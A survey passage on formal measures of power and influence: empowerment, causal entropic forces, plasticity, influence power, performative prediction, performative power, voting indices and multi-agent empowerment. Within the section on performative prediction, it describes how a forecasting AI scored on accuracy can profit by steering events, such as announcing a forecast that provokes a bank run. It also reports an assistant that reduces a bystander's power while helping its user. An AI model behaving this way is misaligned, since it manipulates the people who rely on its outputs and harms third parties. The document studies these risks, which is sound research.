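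Martius and colleagues then turned the measure into a rule for changing a robot's behaviour as it moves. The robot learns to predict its next sensor readings, and the rule estimates how small prediction errors grow over a short time. The rule then adjusts the controller so that small fluctuations grow more, which pushes the robot out of monotonous behaviour. In simulations where the robots had no task or description of their own bodies, physically connected robots began to cooperate without a central controller, and a humanoid robot developed a wide variety of movements that depended on its body and surroundings.

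Chen and Prokopenko (2025), in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, compared predictive information and empowerment in the Ising model of a magnet, here a 50-by-50 grid of sites that each point up or down. The stronger the coupling between neighbouring sites, the more they tend to point the same way. Chen and Prokopenko treated each site as a simple agent that can flip or stay as it is, and that senses only its energy, which depends on how many of its four neighbours point the same way as it does.

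If two neighbours point up and two point down, flipping the site leaves its energy unchanged, so its empowerment is zero. Otherwise, flipping changes the energy, and empowerment is 1 bit. Without coupling, the neighbours are evenly split in 6 of their 16 arrangements, so average empowerment is 10/16 = 0.625 bits. With strong coupling, almost all sites point the same way, so even splits are rare and average empowerment approaches 1 bit.

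A site's potential influence on what it senses is greatest under strong coupling, but the site almost never uses that influence. Because sites hardly ever flip, their energy stays the same and predictive information falls almost to zero. Predictive information peaks at weak coupling under one standard rule for flipping sites, and under another it peaks near the critical point, where the magnet changes from disorder to order.

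### Keeping many futures open

Another proposal from physics concerns the variety of possible futures. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, start from all the paths a system could take from its present state over a fixed period. The causal path entropy of the state is the entropy of these paths. It is high if many different futures are about equally likely. They then imagine a force that pushes the system towards states with higher path entropy:

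force = a constant × the slope of the path entropy at the present state

A particle beside the wall of a box, for instance, has fewer paths open to it than one in the middle, so the force pushes it away from the wall. According to *Causal Entropic Forces*, simple simulated systems under this force showed behaviour resembling tool use and social cooperation.

Mann and Garnett's *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) applies the idea to groups of animals by giving every available future path the same probability. Suppose an animal comes to a fork where the left branch leads to one path and the right branch to three. Each of the four paths gets a probability of 1/4, so the animal goes right with probability 3/4. If the animal itself chooses which branch to take at every fork, path entropy does reflect its options.

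But chance can also produce many futures. On the random panel, ten presses can light the lamps in 1,024 equally likely sequences, which is 10 bits of path entropy, although the user has no influence over which sequence occurs. A user who presses buttons at random on the reliable panel gets the same 10 bits. Counting the buttons as part of the path makes the measure more misleading, because the random panel then has 20 bits and the reliable panel still has 10.

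Suppose the user can enter one of two rooms. The first has the reliable panel. The second has a panel with four lamps, one of which lights at random whatever the user does. For a single press, the lamps' path entropy is at most 1 bit in the first room and 2 bits in the second, so the force would push the user into the second room, where they control nothing. Like Franzmeyer and colleagues' entropic choice, causal path entropy measures control only when the agent's own choices produce the variety.

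Kappen's *Comment* (2013) objects instead that path entropy can fail to produce any force. If time passes in discrete steps, and what happens next depends only on the present state, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies added at each step. If the random disturbances are also equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same entropy wherever the system started, so path entropy has no slope and there is no force. For example, someone on an endless pavement who tosses a coin to decide whether to step left or right has 10 bits of path entropy over ten steps, whatever their starting point. Kappen suggests using the entropy of the paths relative to a reference process, which does depend on the starting point, but notes that the original paper doesn't specify everything needed to calculate it. Kappen also mentions that walls might make a difference.

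The random panel adds to this objection. In discrete time and without walls, uniform noise produces no force, and noise that varies from place to place produces a force towards the noisier places, regardless of how much the agent can control.

Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, objects that the paper's main relations had appeared a decade earlier in work Canessa co-wrote. Canessa also calls it "only partially true" that the adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths. Wissner-Gross and Freer do not seem to have published a reply to either comment.

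### Plasticity and a shared budget

Predictive information leaves out the agent's actions, whereas plasticity measures how much observations affect them. Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity in a given environment as the directed information from its observations to its actions. The user who copies the lamps on the random panel therefore has 1 bit of plasticity. So does a user who always presses the button of the *other* colour, because the response need not be sensible. A third user, who predicts the lamps perfectly but always presses red, has none, because observations don't change what this user does.

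The definition treats agent and environment symmetrically, because each sends signals to the other. The agent's plasticity is the environment's influence on it, and the environment's plasticity is the agent's influence on it. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with poker. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can choose from, and the more Bob's play can depend on hers.

Under the conservation law for directed information, the sum of the two flows over any one period can't exceed the number of bits that either the actions or the observations could carry. Csaky adds that if everything passes through an interface with a capacity of, say, 10 bits, the two flows together can't exceed 10 bits. An agent that uses all 10 for commands can't respond to anything it observes during that period.

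Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, a coin toss decides whether the light is on, and the lever does nothing. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely. In between, the lever works more often the further right the room is. The mouse gets the most new information on the left and has the most influence on the right, so it can't maximize both at once. It could, however, spend time learning on the left before moving to the right.

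The budget limits the flow of information under the policy the agent actually follows, which can differ greatly from control. A thermostat that always turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above keeps the room warm. But its actions depend entirely on the temperatures it has already measured, so they add no information to those measurements, and the directed information from its actions to the temperature is zero. So the budget doesn't imply that an agent must give up control in the ordinary sense in order to respond to what it observes.

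In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) calculated the policy that maximises plasticity in a small world with two states and two actions. The actions determine what happens next in one state but not in the other. The resulting agent had about 0.92 bits of plasticity per step, but no information flowed from its actions to later states. This was because the agent always took the same action in each state, even though its actions could still determine what happened next in the controllable state.

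In a larger world, the agent could cross a bridge to either of two rooms. In one room it could move freely, and in the other every action sent it to a random square. It went to the random room, where there was always something new to react to. Maximising plasticity, like following causal path entropy, can therefore lead an agent away from places where it has control.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge another odd result, that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment. The agent's actions fully determine its observations, so the observations count as providing no information, even if the agent had no idea what it would see. A visitor who reads a fixed setting through the cabinet window would have no plasticity, whatever they did with the information. Abel and colleagues suggest that basing the measure on the agent's memory or beliefs could avoid this.

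### Why the best predictor may be a useless lever

People often want a forecast so they can prevent something bad. But the variable that best predicts the event may not help them prevent it, as with Cheryl's bananas, and a much weaker predictor may be more useful.

Suppose a factory boiler has a hidden filter that is blocked one day in five. A warning light shows the filter's state correctly 95% of the time, but nobody acts on it. Each morning, the operator tosses a coin to set the boiler's pump to slow or fast. When the filter is blocked, the boiler fails with probability 0.9 if the pump is slow and 0.5 if it is fast. When the filter is clear, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05.

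| | Warning light | Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure when seen in each position | 0.59 (on), 0.08 (off) | 0.26 (slow), 0.14 (fast) |
| Probability of failure when someone sets the position | 0.20 (on), 0.20 (off) | 0.26 (slow), 0.14 (fast) |

The warning light is by far the better predictor. But the blocked filter causes both the warning and most of the failures, so disconnecting the bulb would not change the probability of failure. The pump's speed is a weak predictor of whether the boiler will fail on a given day, yet running the pump fast every day would reduce the overall probability of failure from 0.20 to 0.14.

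Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Measuring Influence in Avoiding Undesired Future*, propose a measure of how useful such levers are, called influence power. The variables occur in a fixed order. The decision-maker can either set each one or let it take its natural value and observe it. To calculate the influence power of a variable, one compares two probabilities of avoiding the bad event:

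influence power = probability if one sets the variable in the best way − probability if one lets it occur and observes it

Both probabilities assume that the decision-maker makes the best choices about later variables. The pump has an influence power of 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06. The light has zero, because the best policy is to run the pump fast whatever the light shows.

Influence power measures how useful one variable is for one goal, so it doesn't measure an agent's power over outcomes in general. It also leaves out costs. If running the pump fast were expensive, the operator might want to do so only when the light was on, and the light would then become useful as evidence.

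### When information is worth more than a direct effect

Tao and colleagues show that influence power isn't always highest for the strongest causes of the outcome. One of their examples is a skin test for an allergy. Half of all patients have the allergy, and without a test the doctor can't tell which. A drug always cures patients who don't have it and never cures patients who do. Without the drug, 40% of patients recover. The test is positive for 90% of patients with the allergy and for nobody else.

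Without the test, the doctor does best to give everyone the drug, and 50% recover. With the test, 45% of patients test positive and don't get the drug, and 40% of them recover, which is 18% of all patients. The other 55% get the drug, which cures the half of all patients who don't have the allergy, so 68% recover in total. If one patient in ten would have had the test anyway, the average without intervention is 0.1 × 0.68 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.518, and the influence power of the test is 0.162. The test itself cures nobody, and its influence power would be zero if the doctor already knew who had the allergy.

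Setting a variable can also destroy information. In another of the paper's examples, retold here with a trader, the economy is equally likely to be in either of two hidden states, and consumer demand indicates the state correctly 90% of the time. A bold strategy always makes a profit in one state and never in the other, while a cautious strategy makes a profit 40% of the time in both. If the trader observes demand, they can usually choose the right strategy, and they make a profit with probability 0.65. If they set demand artificially instead, they learn nothing from it and can do no better than 0.5. The influence power of demand is therefore −0.15. Yet demand also affects which strategy the firm would adopt by default, so raising it has a small positive causal effect of 0.08 on the probability of a profit.

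A strong cause can also have zero influence power. In a chain where one variable affects a second, which affects the outcome, changing the first may raise the probability of success by as much as 0.64. But if the decision-maker can set the second variable directly, changing the first adds nothing.

Tao and colleagues tested the measure on three artificial tasks and on a model of coral reefs around Bermuda. Evaluating every combination of choices quickly becomes impractical, so they used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of choices and explores the promising ones more often. They estimated the probabilities from 10,000 simulated cases and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method achieved the desired outcome.

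| Method | Trader | Farmer | Doctor | Bermuda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 37.6 | 10.1 | 39.8 | 2.3 |
| Make the best single change | 51.0 | 62.9 | 50.8 | 62.0 |
| Use correlations | 47.7 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 19.1 |
| Use average causal effects | 51.1 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 69.6 |
| Change everything possible | 50.8 | 63.2 | 51.1 | 72.7 |
| Use influence power | 60.9 | 63.9 | 65.3 | 75.2 |

Influence power helped most in the trader and doctor tasks, where the decision-maker had to observe something before acting. It made no difference in the farmer task, where one variable mattered most and every method that changed anything found it.

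In the Bermuda task, the aim was to keep the reef's rate of calcification, the process by which corals build their skeletons, within a desired range. The decision-maker could change five variables, including the water's alkalinity and nutrients. The method based on correlations succeeded only 19.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the method based on causal effects. This large difference arose because the first method chose values by the outcomes that usually accompany them, while the second chose values by the outcomes that setting them would produce. Influence power did only 2.5 percentage points better than changing everything. The team tested all the methods on linear equations fitted to 50 real observations, rather than on the reef itself, so the results depend on how well the equations describe the reef.

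## How much does a predictor change what it predicts?

The factory's warning light had no effect on the boiler because nobody acted on it. If the operator had shut the boiler down whenever the light came on, the light would have prevented many of the failures it predicted, and it would have looked less accurate. Forecasts about people often change what they predict. A traffic app that predicts a clear road sends drivers there, and the road fills up. A video site that predicts a viewer will like a video shows it prominently, which makes the viewer more likely to watch it. Researchers call such forecasts performative.

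### Can a public forecast still come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any forecast published with enough authority. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. On a graph of the outcome against the published forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, a forecast comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast comes true even after it is published.

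The argument fails if a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden change in how people react. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when the app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and all take it otherwise. The road is then clear after every forecast of 50% or more and jammed after every lower one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can overcome this problem by randomising. If the app announces 49% on half the days and 50% on the rest, the road jams on half of all days, almost exactly as forecast. A driver who kept separate records for each forecast would notice that the road always jams after "49%", so in this example the guarantee holds only for tests that treat nearly equal forecasts as nearly the same. The forecaster can do this without knowing how people react, just by publishing forecasts and observing the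 results.

### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In the paper's framework, the distribution D(θ) depends on the model in use, whose adjustable numbers are θ. D(θ) describes the data that would result from intervening to install the model, just as P(migraine | do(banana)) describes what happens when a coin toss decides Cheryl's breakfast. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about.

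A model is *stable* if no other model has a lower average error on the data the first one brings about. It is *optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average error on the data it brings about itself.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, retold here with a song. A music service predicts whether listeners will finish a new song. Half of them are fans of the genre. The model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θ for fans and 0.5 − θ for everyone else. If the service treats all listeners alike (θ = 0), 70% of fans and 30% of the others finish the song. The service promotes the song to listeners with high predictions, so the share who finish it depends on θ: 0.7 + 0.2θ of fans and 0.3 − 0.2θ of the others. The average squared error is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ².

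| θ | Prediction for fans | Fans who then finish the song | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Engineers who start with θ = 0 see that 70% of fans finish the song and retrain the model to predict 70%. The new model raises the share to 74%, so they retrain again, and the predictions settle at 75%, where further retraining doesn't change them. The optimal model overstates the fans' interest by almost seven percentage points. The overstatement adds some error, but the extra promotion makes listeners' behaviour more one-sided and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the overstatement adds.

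Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model and the error measure is suitably smooth and curved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that, even under these conditions, the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model. If the data jump in response to small changes in the model, there may be no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a case like the traffic app, where an optimal model exists but no stable one does. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to searching for an equilibrium. It holds that every model in practical use changes its surroundings, and that institutions should respond by continually supervising it.

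### Learning or steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that there are now "two ways to be good at prediction". A model can fit the existing data well, which they call learning, or it can move the data to where prediction is easier, which they call steering. They split performative risk accordingly:

performative risk = error on the existing data + change in error when the data shift

When the music service replaces the stable model with the optimal one, its error on the existing data rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944. The shift in listeners' behaviour then lowers the error by 0.0111, to 0.1833.

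A model's final error doesn't show how the model achieved it. Suppose two services each predict 80% for half their listeners and 20% for the rest, and both turn out to be right. The first service's listeners already had those tastes. The second service's listeners were all alike, but it created the difference it predicted by putting the song at the top of the screen for half of them and placing it far down for the others. Both services have a squared error of 0.16, and their records look the same. As Perdomo points out, someone who saw only such records might conclude that the model was an excellent predictor with no influence at all. To tell the two services apart, someone would have to change the predictions for some listeners at random and see whether their behaviour changed.

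A high error is just as ambiguous. If a school helps pupils who are predicted to drop out and the help works, many of them stay and the predictions look wrong. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) add that a model's current users may react differently from the wider population. In the worst case, current users act as the model predicts and everyone else acts against its predictions, so the model looks most accurate when its record is least useful for judging how well it will predict new users' behaviour.

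Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can therefore reward steering. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem because some researchers have proposed AI systems that only make forecasts as a safer alternative to ones that act. In one example, a newspaper's AI announces the probability of a bank run, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for how readers react, announcing 10%, 60% or 90% would make the actual probability of a run match the forecast.

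None of these three minimises the expected squared error. Announcing 3% makes the probability of a run about 8% and gives an error of 0.078. Announcing 100% makes the probability 94.6% and gives an error of 0.054, the lowest available. Under this scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs when forecasts have no effect, but here they get it by announcing a forecast that makes a run very likely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a score-maximising forecast short of certainty almost never matches what the forecaster expects to happen after publishing it. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that make the mismatch arbitrarily small, provided the forecaster's influence is bounded. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two answers.

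### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a firm could move people's data if it tried:

performative power = max over actions *f* of the average, over people *u*, of the expected distance between z(*u*) and z_f(*u*)

Here z(*u*) is a person's current data, and z_f(*u*) is what that data would be if the firm took action *f*. Anyone applying the measure must choose the people, the data, the actions and the distance. For a video site, the data could be the minutes each viewer spends on a certain kind of video, or the features of each creator's channel. Hardt and colleagues designed the measure for competition authorities, who often struggle to say which market a digital platform belongs to. The measure doesn't require them to define the market or know what the firm wants.

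The two-button panel fits the definition if we treat the user as the firm, the panel as the only "person", and the probability that the red lamp lights as the data point.

| Wiring | Performative power, user now always presses red | Performative power, user now tosses a coin | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliable | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Noisy | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.531 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
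| Swapped | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Performative power measures a departure from the status quo, so it depends on what the agent is already doing. A user who always presses red and one who tosses a coin have the same empowerment on the reliable panel, but the first can change the probability from 1 to 0, while the second can change it only from 0.5 to 0 or 1.

The result also depends on the data point being a probability. If it were the lamp that lights, the definition would compare that lamp with the one that would have lit after another press. On the random panel, these differ half the time if chance decides each one separately, so a user with no influence would score 0.5.

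The two measures can also rank agents differently. Suppose one platform has a single alternative setting, which makes everyone watch for an extra 60 minutes a day. Another has 16 settings, which add anything from 0 to 15 minutes. The first has a performative power of 60 minutes and an empowerment of 1 bit, while the second has a performative power of 15 minutes and an empowerment of 4 bits. Performative power measures the size of the largest change. Empowerment depends on how many results the agent can tell apart, so it would be the same if each setting added ten times as many minutes.

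The size of a change depends on the distance used to measure it. For changes to creators' channels, Hardt and colleagues suggest a distance that reflects either the burden on creators or the harm to viewers, depending on which is the concern. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) rates a model separately on how strongly it shifts the data and on how much the consequences matter.

Measuring a predictor's power to steer also requires choosing which actions to list. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) considers institutions that disclose one model but use another to decide outcomes. People adapt to the model they are shown, so a list of only the models in use would omit a way of steering them.

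### What low power rules out

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little by steering. If the firm just trains a model on existing data, that model's performative risk exceeds the optimal model's by at most 4LP, where P is performative power and L is the most that the error can change per unit of change in the data. No available model moves the data further than P from where they are now, so the data before and after a deployment are at most 2P apart, and a model's error changes by at most 2LP. Applying this bound once to the trained model and once to the optimal one gives 4LP.

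A firm without this power can only adapt to people as they are. Hardt and colleagues compare it to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. But the theorem's limit on the gain from steering can be very loose. With the stable model in place, the music service can move the share of fans who finish the song from 75% to anywhere between 70% and 80%, so its performative power is 0.05. L is 1, because changing one listener's behaviour changes the squared error by at most 1. The theorem therefore allows a gain of up to 0.20, while the actual gain is 0.004. High performative power doesn't show that a firm steers people or that it would benefit from doing so.

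### Moving search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how far a search engine can redirect clicks by rearranging its results. They had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that altered the page before the user saw it. For each new search, the extension randomly either left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or combined hiding with a swap. The change took about 40 milliseconds, and a user who repeated a search got the same arrangement. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, of which 45,625 remained after the team discarded each person's first four days and other unreliable data.

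Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place. Moving it down one place reduced this share to 24%, and moving it down two places reduced it by 27 percentage points, or more than half. Google could also make much larger changes, so 0.27 is a lower bound on its performative power over clicks on the first result, at least for these users. On searches with a shopping box, which produced only 3.2% of the recorded events, moving the first result down one place and also showing advertisements and boxes reduced its clicks by 66%.

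Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks, so every ranking was close to stable, meaning that an algorithm trained on those clicks would tend to keep whatever order it started with. Google's order also reflected relevance, because its own first result received more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when moved there. Clicks on a top result therefore depend partly on what users want and partly on where Google puts it, and separating the two required random swaps.

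The team recruited participants they knew or contacted personally, so the sample wasn't representative. The Bing results rest on only about 600 searches. The method also assumes that a swap on one search doesn't affect behaviour on the next, which is plausible for small, occasional changes. If Google shuffled its results permanently, users might leave or learn to look further down the page. The European Commission had to stop a similar experiment on Bing after a week because users noticed the drop in quality.

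The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. To show how the measure could inform such a case, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a rival site that gets 80% of its traffic from Google, with 70% of those referrals coming when it ranks first or second. They take the 66% loss for the first position and reduce it by a fifth to allow for the second. On these figures, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). This illustrates how to combine the numbers, but it doesn't estimate any real company's losses, because it applies an effect measured on a small share of searches to a hypothetical site.

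In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a similar extension in a larger experiment on the AI-written summaries that Google now shows above the results of many searches. They assigned each of 1,065 people in the United States to one version of Google for two weeks, which gave users some time to adapt. Summaries appeared for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. Hiding the summaries didn't change how many searches people made or how many ads they clicked.

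Agarwal and Sen don't use the term "performative power", but their experiment gives a lower bound on it of 0.23 clicks per search where a summary appears and about 0.1 across all searches. Users were equally satisfied with and without the summaries, so the same experiment would have detected no power if power were measured by satisfaction instead of clicks.

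## How is power measured when several agents affect the same outcome?

The number of clicks a website gets depends on where Google ranks it and on what each user decides to do. When several agents affect an outcome, each agent's power over it depends on how the others behave. The simplest case is a vote, and voting researchers distinguished early on between having power and getting one's way.

A voter's *decisiveness* is the probability that changing their vote would change the result. Their *success* is the probability that the result matches their vote. Suppose three people vote on whether to light a red or a blue lamp, each choosing by a fair coin toss, and the majority wins. A voter is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. A voter is successful when at least one of the others picks the same colour, which happens three quarters of the time. A bystander whose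 vote isn't counted has a decisiveness of zero but still has a success of one half.

The number of votes someone holds is a poor guide to their decisiveness or their success. If three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats and a bill needs 51 votes, any two parties can pass it, so all three are equally decisive. Felsenthal and Machover credit Luther Martin, a delegate to the convention that drafted the US Constitution, with exposing the fallacy of equating votes with power in a pamphlet. Lionel Penrose published a measure of decisiveness in 1946, and John Banzhaf proposed an equivalent one in 1965. Douglas Rae introduced the first measure of success in 1969.

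### Power and luck

The political theorist Brian Barry asked in 1980 whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. *Power and Luck* (2012), which criticises how Barry drew the line between the two, quotes his definition of power as an ability to change outcomes in the direction one desires. Barry summed up the difference in an equation:

success = decisiveness + luck

Luck here is the probability of getting one's way without being decisive, so it need not involve chance. With independent, fair votes it is easy to calculate. Whenever a voter is not decisive, the others have already settled the result, and the voter's coin matches it half the time. Luck is therefore (1 − decisiveness)/2, which gives

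success = 1/2 + decisiveness/2

For the three voters, Rae's measure is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. In 1979, Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley established the relation for voting rules in general and called Rae's measure "nothing but the Banzhaf index in disguise".

*Success versus decisiveness* (2004) proves that the relation holds for every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. The table shows the results for one of the three voters under other assumptions.

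| How the three people vote | Decisiveness | Luck | Success | 1/2 + decisiveness/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Each independently picks red 90% of the time | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| All share a leaning towards red, which could be anything from 0 to 100% | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| All three always agree | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The other two always agree with each other and never with this voter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

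If all three voters always agree, each always gets their way, but none could change the result alone. A voter whom the other two always oppose couldn't change the result alone either, and never gets their way. Both voters are therefore equally decisive, even though only the first gets the outcomes they want.

The shared leaning in the third row is the assumption behind the Shapley–Shubik index of 1954, the main alternative to Banzhaf's. Under the same voting rule, this assumption gives each voter a decisiveness of one third instead of one half. Small changes in assumptions about voters matter far more in large electorates. With a million other voters who toss fair coins, a voter has about one chance in 1,250 of breaking a tie. If each of the others picks red with probability 0.51, the chance is about one in 10⁹⁰. *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations* (Laruelle and Valenciano,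 2005) concludes that measuring either quantity requires both the voting rule and the voters' behaviour.

Even with fair coins, decisiveness can hide a difference between how often supporters and opponents get their way. If a proposal needs all three votes, each voter is decisive one time in four, whether they vote for or against. But a voter in favour gets their way only one time in four, while an opponent always does. *Success versus decisiveness* notes that member states of the European Union worry particularly about having proposals they oppose imposed on them, and argues that success is the better standard for judging voting rules. Success is a reasonable standard for choosing a rule, but as a measure of power it has the same flaw as capability, because it credits people with results that would have happened anyway.

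### Should a power index include preferences?

Voters don't vote at random, and some researchers wanted to measure power using what is known about voters' aims. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, describe an index they had developed earlier, which combines the voting rules with the actors' preferences and strategic reasoning. Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, rejected the idea of basing a power index on preferences.

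Their best argument is that power is an ability, which an actor has whether or not anyone wants to use it, just as salt is soluble even if it stays dry. A president who could veto every bill but likes them all has as much power as one who vetoes half. If an index gives actors higher scores the closer the result is to what they want, some will score highly because their preferences are common, which is what Barry calls luck.

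Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, agree that liking an outcome doesn't make anyone powerful. Their best argument is that other people's preferences determine what a player can choose between. They quote David Hume, who wrote that he was as safe from an armed enemy who feared the magistrate as he would be if the enemy were in chains. Someone who considered only what the enemy could physically do would wrongly conclude that Hume was in mortal danger.

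Napel and Widgrén also criticize Braham and Holler's distinction between preferences and constraints. Braham and Holler would remove "arrive by lift" from the options of a person with a phobia of lifts, but keep it for a person who always takes the stairs for exercise. Napel and Widgrén see no good place to draw the line, because strong dislike gradually becomes phobia. They add that calling something soluble doesn't settle how soluble it is. Similarly, they argue, saying how much power someone has requires weighting the situations in which that person could make a difference, and situations that other people's aims rule out should get no weight.

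Napel and Widgrén have the better case on this point, because treating others' choices as coin tosses is also an assumption about how they will behave, and often a bad one. A player's own preferences are harder to handle. A measure can average over them, as Heitzig and Potham do with goals, so that nobody scores highly for wanting what they would have got anyway. But others may respond to what they *think* a player wants. In Napel and Widgrén's example, what Muammar Gaddafi could buy with Libya's oil money depended on what foreign governments believed he would do with imported chemicals and machine parts, so his options would have been different if he had wanted something else.

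*Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004) offers a framework that can accommodate both sides. It defines a player's power in a particular case as how sensitive the outcome is to that player, and their power in advance as the average of this sensitivity over possible preferences, actions and procedures. The older indices are special cases. The choice of index may also matter less in practice than the dispute suggests. Hoerner, Mayer and Napel (2025) studied committees with unequal voting weights, including large shareholders in S&P 100 companies, and found that the traditional indices approximate voting success well.

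### A second person with a switch

The same difficulty arises when agents act one after another. Suppose a second person can disconnect the reliable two-button panel before either lamp lights. The rows of this table differ only in what they assume about the second person, not in the wiring, buttons or switch.

| What the second person does | Chance of red for a user who wants red | Chance of blue for a user who wants blue | User's empowerment (bits) |
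|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the panel connected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disconnects it half the time, at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disconnects it if the user reaches for blue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always disconnects it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So we can't measure the user's power without specifying how the second person will behave. The measures also differ in the third row. The user can still produce two distinguishable results, a red lamp and no lamp, so empowerment remains 1 bit. But the user can never get the blue lamp, so individual power, with the two lamps as goals, falls from 1 bit to zero.

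Adding the two people's power doesn't give the power of the pair. If the panel stays connected, the user has 1 bit. If the user is going to press red, the second person also has 1 bit, because they choose between a red lamp and none. The sum is 2 bits, but there are only three possible results, so together they can control at most log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The sum can also be too low. Three voters who always agree have no decisiveness individually, although they completely control the result as a group. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could define a group's power separately, based on which shared goals it could attain.

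This measure of individual power relies on a model of how everyone else will behave, including the AI system doing the measuring, so a person's power depends partly on what that system plans to do.

### Other agents as noise

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends empowerment to groups by treating other agents' actions as noise. A thruster with an effort budget of 3 and a noise level of 1 has a capacity of ½ log₂(1 + 3/1) = 1 bit. If a neighbour's movements add 2 to the noise, the capacity falls to ½ log₂(1 + 3/3) = 0.5 bits.

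The neighbour faces the same problem in reverse, so each agent in turn finds the best way to divide its effort, given the noise the others currently produce. This repeats until no agent's division changes appreciably. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could raise its empowerment by changing only its own division. Each agent then moves in the direction that raises its empowerment fastest, assuming the others do nothing for the moment.

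Shah and his co-authors first simulated two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each pendulum was controlled by an agent that could twist its own hinge and sensed only its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the other down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. If the right-hand agent instead tried to maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left one could get upright even when it was too weak to do so alone.

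They then simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the same way as their neighbours. Each agent could also steer, and sensed only its own heading. When the agents did not seek empowerment, the flock lined up in a single direction and average empowerment fell steadily, because their neighbours' influence left agents with little control over their own headings. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

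In a version with 100 agents, all but one acted to maximise the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved against the rest of the flock, whose members aligned with each other and gave up their own freedom of direction. These results depend on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues contrast them with earlier work in which agents that kept many *visual* futures open formed a flock that stayed together and aligned.

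### Helping one person at another's expense

The leader's followers gave up their freedom on purpose, but a person can also lose power as a side effect of an assistant helping someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested this in 400 randomly generated layouts of a five-by-five grid. A user and a bystander each walked to a goal square and got a new goal whenever they reached one. An AI assistant could move boxes that blocked their way. It was rewarded only for helping the user, either by raising the user's empowerment or by working towards the user's inferred goal. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment under this assistant with the bystander's empowerment under one that acted at random.

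| What the assistant could do | Layouts where the bystander lost empowerment: assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Layouts where the bystander lost empowerment: assistant pursued the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
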